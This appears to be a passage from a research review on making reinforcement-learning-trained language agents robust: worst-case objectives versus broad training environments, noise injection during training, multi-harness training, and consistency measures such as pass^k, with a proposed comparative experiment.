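Panaganti and colleagues say they did not systematically test distribution shift, and that generalising beyond the training distribution was not a main aim. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It adds a robust objective to an existing training method and tests the resulting Llama3-8B model on school maths, the same problems in Spanish or with a different prompt, harder competition problems, and graduate-level science. Only the two robust versions matched or beat the original method on every test. DAPO, for example, did worse than the original on the Spanish problems.

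This is encouraging for changes in wording, language and difficulty. But the model answered each question in one reply, so the result is weak evidence about how an agent would handle unfamiliar tools. The experiment also did not test whether adding Spanish problems to ordinary training would have worked as well.

Some objectives with a worst-case element would not give extra weight to environments where the agent performs poorly. The CVaR objective in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* takes the worst fraction of responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. This discourages occasional bad answers, but an environment that supplies 1% of the prompts still gets 1% of the weight in the average.

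Methods that adjust the training mixture to raise average performance can move training away from the model's weakest environment. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train more on domains where the model is learning and where the gradient points in a similar direction to the other domains' gradients. Across six domains, this raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points over the alternatives, and every domain did better than under random sampling. Training on maths was among the least helpful to the other domains, so the method trained on it less. It would also train less on a hospital system with unusual rules, even if that were the model's weakest environment.

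### Breadth at a fixed budget

The evidence for breadth comes from training without an explicit worst-case objective. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 programming problems, drawn either from one environment or from four. Spreading the same number of problems over four environments improved results on maths, which was outside the training domain. All the runs used ordinary GRPO.

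Zhu and colleagues tested their visual agents, all trained with the same amount of compute, in held-out environments. The table shows success rates in single-reply environments and normalised returns in environments that take several steps, for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training environments | 4B, single reply | 4B, several steps | 8B, single reply | 8B, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
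| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| 30, spread evenly over categories | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30, chosen by the abilities they train | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

Training on all 200 environments instead of 30 evenly spread ones slightly lowered the single-reply scores and raised the others by 1.2 and 3.0 points. A carefully chosen set of 30 did better than either. With 200 environments, each gets less training, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not have been fully trained on some of them, so the larger set could do better with more training. They report only averages over the held-out environments and weight the training environments equally.

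### The missing comparison

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare worst-case weighting with added breadth on held-out environments at equal compute. Few studies have examined worst-case training for language models. In May 2026, Corrado and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that applied distributionally robust optimisation to reinforcement learning, including Tencent's.

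The experiment would need at least four training conditions, combining few or many environments with equal or worst-case weights. Zeng and colleagues' RLVE suite would suit a first version because it has nested sets of 16 and 256 training environments and another 50 held out. The researchers would have to remove held-out environments that closely resemble training ones and add some from another source. A later version should use agents with tools, because RLVE's problems need only one reply.

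All four conditions should use the ratio-preserving sampler. Otherwise a gain from better sampling could be mistaken for a gain from worst-case weighting, as it would have been in Ramesh and colleagues' three-task experiment. The compute budget should include discarded rollouts, which are more common in hard environments.

With 256 environments and 256 prompts per step, each environment gets about one prompt per step, so the results of a single step would be far too noisy to set the weights. The method would need running averages and a minimum share for every environment. It could also waste training on impossible environments. Corrado and colleagues assume that a perfect score is attainable until the agent succeeds about half the time. This keeps the method from treating a stalled task as finished, but it would also keep directing training to an impossible one. Running a known solution in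 each environment to check that it can be solved would reduce that risk.

The main result should be accuracy in the worst tenth of held-out environments, alongside the average. Using the same problems to pick the worst environments and to measure accuracy in them would exaggerate the failures, so the researchers should identify the worst five of 50 environments on one set of problems and measure accuracy on another. With 200 new problems in each of the five, the standard error from the choice of problems would be at most about 1.6 percentage points. Variation between training runs could be larger, so the researchers should use several random seeds.

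If worst-case weighting raised the minimum score in training environments but not scores in the worst held-out environments, it would be useful mainly when a developer already knows which systems its customers use. If it helped most with 256 environments, breadth and worst-case weighting would be complements, and developers who have already built large collections would be missing an improvement that takes little extra compute. Testing this would take a modest amount of compute. Ramesh and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter GRPO run took 80 hours on two GPUs. At that rate, four conditions with three seeds each would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, less than twice what Zeng and colleagues used for their main RLVE run.

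## Tests of trained models under noise, changed tools and repeated trials

A model can fail even in an environment it trained in, because a tool returns an error, a user words a request differently, or the model chooses differently on a second attempt. In 2026 several groups tested trained models under changes like these. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised scores under noise, but by less than in clean conditions.

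### Ten thousand environments, with and without noise

*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes an open model with 560 billion parameters from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Meituan trained it in more than 10,000 environments across more than 20 domains. For each domain, an automated pipeline writes over 60 tools and a database, and maps which tools need the results of others. It then builds each environment from that map:

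1. It samples a chain of tools and fills the database so that the chain works.
2. It writes a task that the chain solves, along with a rubric for grading attempts.
3. It adds more tools, but only those whose dependencies are already in place.

Adding tools at random could leave the database inconsistent, so that a correct solution failed and the model learned from a false penalty.

Each environment supplies a single task, and environments in the same domain draw on the same set of tools. Much of this breadth is what Zhang and colleagues call task scaling, within about 20 families of environments. Meituan gave each domain a roughly equal share of each batch and allowed more attempts at tasks with low success rates. It reports that training across domains helped most in the hardest environments, but gives no scores by environment.

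Meituan also added two kinds of noise to the training while keeping the tasks solvable. Instruction noise makes simulated users ambiguous or erratic, and tool noise makes tool calls fail or return inconsistent or partial results. The noise starts mild and becomes harder and more varied once the model does nearly as well with it as without it on the same tasks.

The table shows average success rates over four attempts on VitaBench and τ²-bench.

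| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

When trained without noise, the model gained 8.3 points on the clean version of τ²-bench but only 3.4 on the noisy one. On VitaBench, it gained 18.6 points on the clean version and 7.0 on the noisy one. The share of its VitaBench score that it kept under noise fell from 63% before reinforcement learning to 47% after. Training with noise raised that share to 70% without lowering the clean scores.

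This result is useful because it separates capability from robustness, which developers tend to conflate. The model learned to do more by training in thousands of reliable environments, but much of what it learned depended on tools working properly and users behaving well. This reliability was another feature that never varied in training, so Meituan had to vary it deliberately.

### Noise in half of the attempts

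*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, NoisyAgent, in more detail. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, and the team built its training environments with the ScaleEnv pipeline. The simulated users can be vague, change their minds or add irrelevant details. The tools can fail, cut off a result, return wrong information or add unnecessary text.

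The model attempts each task 64 times, and at most half of the attempts contain noise. Chen and colleagues compute advantages separately for the clean and noisy attempts, which keeps the training signal from depending on which attempts happened to be clean. Suppose the model succeeds in 80% of the clean attempts and 40% of the noisy ones. If the two groups are the same size and share one average of 60%, any success, clean or noisy, has an advantage of 0.82. With separate averages, a noisy success has an advantage of 1.22 and a clean success has 0.5.

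They trained two Qwen3 models and compared the method with the same algorithm trained without noise. The means below are over six categories, three from τ²-bench and three from VitaBench. Travel bookings had the lowest score in every case.

| Model | Training | Clean mean | Noisy mean | Noisy travel bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | None | 19.3 | 14.9 | 0.8 |
| 8 billion | Without noise | 28.6 | 22.1 | 2.8 |
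| 8 billion | With noise | 29.9 | 25.9 | 4.8 |
| 32 billion | None | 28.7 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| 32 billion | Without noise | 35.9 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| 32 billion | With noise | 37.7 | 32.1 | 9.5 |

Again, ordinary training widened the gap between clean and noisy scores, and training with noise narrowed it. Noisy scores rose in all six categories for both models, and so did clean scores. But the weakest category gained only two points, and the smaller model still failed more than 95% of its noisy travel tasks.

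The amount of noise in training mattered more than the schedule for its difficulty. On delivery tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 21.5% under noise with the full method and 20.0% when the difficulty of the noise stayed fixed from the start, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When every training attempt included noise, it scored 13.3%, below the 16.0% it scored after training without noise. Its score in tests without noise also fell, from 21.3% to 14.8%. A developer who made every environment unreliable could therefore end up with a less robust model.

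In noisy retail tasks, the noise-trained model made 11.4 tool calls per episode, compared with 13.7 for the model trained without noise, and wrote about twice as much to the user. Chen and colleagues suggest that clearer messages may reduce the need for further calls.

These gains were probably on kinds of noise that the model had already seen in training, although the test requests were new. The noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench, which most of the same researchers helped to build and which also divides noise into user noise and tool noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real noise can be more complex and can change over time.

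### Why random noise is still an average

Training with random noise maximises expected reward over the disturbances that the noise generator draws, whereas worst-case training would focus on whichever allowed disturbance reduces reward the most.

Suppose a booking tool can go wrong in 20 equally likely ways. The model completes 90% of tasks under 19 of them, but always fails under the last, in which the tool confirms a booking that never went through. Its average success rate is 85.5%, but the rate would be zero against an adversary who always chose the false confirmation, or for a customer whose booking system has that bug.

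The scheduling rule in NoisyAgent focuses even less on the worst case. For each type of noise, it compares success with and without that noise, and when the gap falls below five points, it raises both the difficulty and the share of that type. The model therefore gets more practice with the types of noise it already handles well, while the rule doesn't increase the types it can't handle. This resembles RLVE's rule of raising difficulty after mastery, and probably has the same advantage of continuing to give the model problems it can learn from.

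A developer could get closer to the worst case by drawing several disturbances for each task, running the model on all of them and training on the most damaging. In the example, eight independent draws would include the false confirmation about 34% of the time, compared with 5% for a single draw. But this would also favour disturbances that make a task impossible, such as a tool that never responds. The same problem arose with PAIRED's adversary in mazes. The false confirmation is fair only if the model can check the booking another way.

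Noise must also be kept out of the reward. An agent can practise recovering from a failed tool call, but a failed grader only trains it to treat good work as bad. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint with code. When the software that rendered or scored a painting broke down, the attempt got a zero, the same as a bad painting. Sergio Paniego, who ran the project, changed the code to exclude those attempts from the group.

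### Training inside real harnesses

Deployed models are also often used in a new harness. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL*, harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex have improved partly because developers train models like Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to use them. This helps customers who use a model in its developer's harness, but it also means that the model's score there may be a poor guide to its score in other harnesses.

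Developers of open models can't assume that customers will use one particular harness. FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL* covers reinforcement learning for open models inside real harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. One method puts a proxy, a small relay program, between the harness and the model. A commenter on Hugging Face describes this as intercepting the harness's calls to the model and feeding them into the training loop. The harness runs as it would for a customer, so the model trains with the harness's actual prompts, tool formats and rules for discarding old text. But if the harness rewrites the conversation partway through, one rollout becomes several recorded conversations, and the training algorithm has to divide the final reward among them.

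A specialised harness can raise a model's scores substantially, and *Harness-Zero* (Song, 2026) tries to transfer that benefit into the model's weights. Across office work, tool use and science, a base model completed an average of 23.3% of tasks in a plain harness and 41.7% in a harness optimised for the work. To transfer the benefit, a second agent follows the guidance in the optimised harness and corrects the model's responses before the plain harness carries them out. After fine-tuning on the corrected attempts, the model scored 44.3% in the plain harness alone.

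The model could evidently learn most of what the better harness had supplied. But Song trains the model for one fixed target harness, so the result shows less dependence on a specialised harness but doesn't show whether the model would work in any harness a customer might choose. Lee and colleagues also found that imitation, the method Song uses, can damage a model's ability to operate other harnesses. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores on software repair stayed within two points of each other across three harnesses, so the effect of the harness must also depend on the model and the task.

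### The same calendar, described in words

Sometimes a change in the request alone is enough. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) introduces OpenEnv, an open-source framework from Meta and Hugging Face for building and sharing training environments. Turing, which supplies training data and environments, used it to build Calendar Gym, in which an agent schedules meetings but can see only part of other people's calendars and has no access to some calendars.

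Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the tasks gave an explicit identifier for each calendar, but only about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language, for example as "the design team's calendar". The agent then had to find the right calendar and copy its identifier into the next call. If the rest of the task was as easy as before, agents completed this extra step about 44% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.44 is roughly 0.4.

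The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* reports that more than half of the failures came from malformed arguments to a tool rather than from choosing the wrong tool. For example, an agent might pick the right function for creating a meeting but give it a date in the wrong format. Such mistakes suggest that the agents often chose roughly the right action but got the details of the interface wrong.

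Calendar Gym tests agents that are already trained, so it doesn't show whether broader training would have prevented the drop. It does show that a benchmark can hide a serious weakness by supplying details that real users leave out. A developer could vary how much detail requests include during training with little extra work, because the tools and the correct final state of the calendar stay the same and the verifier needs no changes. Liu and colleagues' addition of irrelevant text took little work for the same reason.

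### What repeated trials measure

Even when nothing in the request or the tools changes, a model may succeed once and then fail. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chances of at least one success in k attempts and of k successes are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

These formulas apply to one task. Across a benchmark, an average success rate of 90% could mean that the model solves every task 90% of the time, or that it always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Average pass^8 is 43% in the first case and 90% in the second. The second model is easier to work with because a user can learn which tasks to avoid. Comparing pass^k with the average success rate helps show whether failures are spread across tasks or confined to particular ones.

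With pass-or-fail rewards, pass^k is the expected result of the worst of k attempts. It therefore measures the worst case over repetitions, but benchmarks average it over tasks. Training for it directly would not help the weakest tasks. For k = 8, a task with success rate $p$ scores $p^8$, whose derivative is $8p^7$, so a small improvement in a task with a 90% success rate would count about 61 times as much as the same improvement in one with 50%. A task that the model almost never solves would get almost no weight. A developer who wants both consistency and high worst-task accuracy therefore needs to train for them separately.

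### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined repeated attempts with small changes to the question. Its 544 questions are easy for most people. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

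The researchers, who work at Google, tested 18 models, sampling six answers to each question from each model. From these they estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each. This measure is strict. If a model gets five of six answers right on one question, its single-try accuracy there is 83%, but only five of the 15 possible sets of four answers are all correct. Its pass^4 on that question, the estimated chance of getting four attempts all right, is therefore one-third. Its score for the whole family is then at most one-third, even if it answers the other three questions perfectly.

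The top five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, and for every family they got at least one of 16 answers right. But their scores for getting all 16 right ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. The 12 models that the researchers chose as representative differed little in how many families they could solve at least once, which was 98.5% or more for each model, but the lowest score among them for getting all 16 right was 18.6%.

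The top five models' errors must cluster in a minority of families. If a model had a 98% chance of answering each question correctly, with errors scattered at random, it would get 16 in a row only 72% of the time, and all five did better than that. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. The apparent lack of consistency is therefore partly a specific weakness, of a kind that worst-group accuracy would also detect.

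The exam doesn't measure how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. This makes it closer to an adversarial test than to a test with random noise. The panel's models were somewhat older, and most of the 18 models evaluated came out after the questions were finished. Comparing new models with the panel would exaggerate progress, because the panel's mistakes determined which questions stayed in.

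People make mistakes on these questions too. Four people answered the original question in each family, and 90.8% of their answers were right. All four were right on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%. That figure compares different people, so it doesn't measure how consistent one person is, but it shows that getting every answer right is a high standard even for simple problems.

The researchers had the model answer each question in one reply, without tools or a harness, so that the results would reflect the model alone. An agent that makes 20 dependent decisions has many more chances to go wrong, though it may also notice an error and correct it.

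### Do better models become more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability had improved less than their capability across the models tested. Larger models were generally more robust and safer, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right, but they were often less consistent. Many models were still sensitive to superficial changes in prompt wording.

Part of the drop in consistency may come from how the study measures it. On its measure of outcome consistency, a small model that solves a task 10% of the time scores 0.64 because it nearly always fails, while a larger model that solves the task 60% of the time scores 0.04. Most users would still prefer the larger model. As models improve, they go from almost always failing a task to solving it some of the time, and only later solve it reliably. A benchmark with many hard tasks will include many at that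 middle stage.

Across repeated runs, the agents also chose similar kinds of action but took them in different orders. The order does not matter when an agent is looking up a hotel and a train, but it does if the agent sometimes pays before checking the cancellation terms.

### Tracing a failure back to training

Developers mostly don't disclose their training mixtures, so none of these weaknesses in released models can be traced to too little breadth. The visual errors in Humanity's First Exam could come from a shortage of visual environments, but they could equally come from the part of the model that processes images, or from pre-training. The agents in Calendar Gym may have produced malformed arguments because they had practised with too few tools, or only because their harness expected a different format.

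Both Meituan and Chen et al. avoided this problem for noise by training the same starting models with and without it. They didn't vary the number of environments in the same way. A developer that knows its own training mixture can more easily explain its model's failures. Moonshot knew that Kimi K3 had never trained without its earlier reasoning, so it could explain why the model becomes unstable when that reasoning is missing, whereas an outside tester would have seen only the unstable output.
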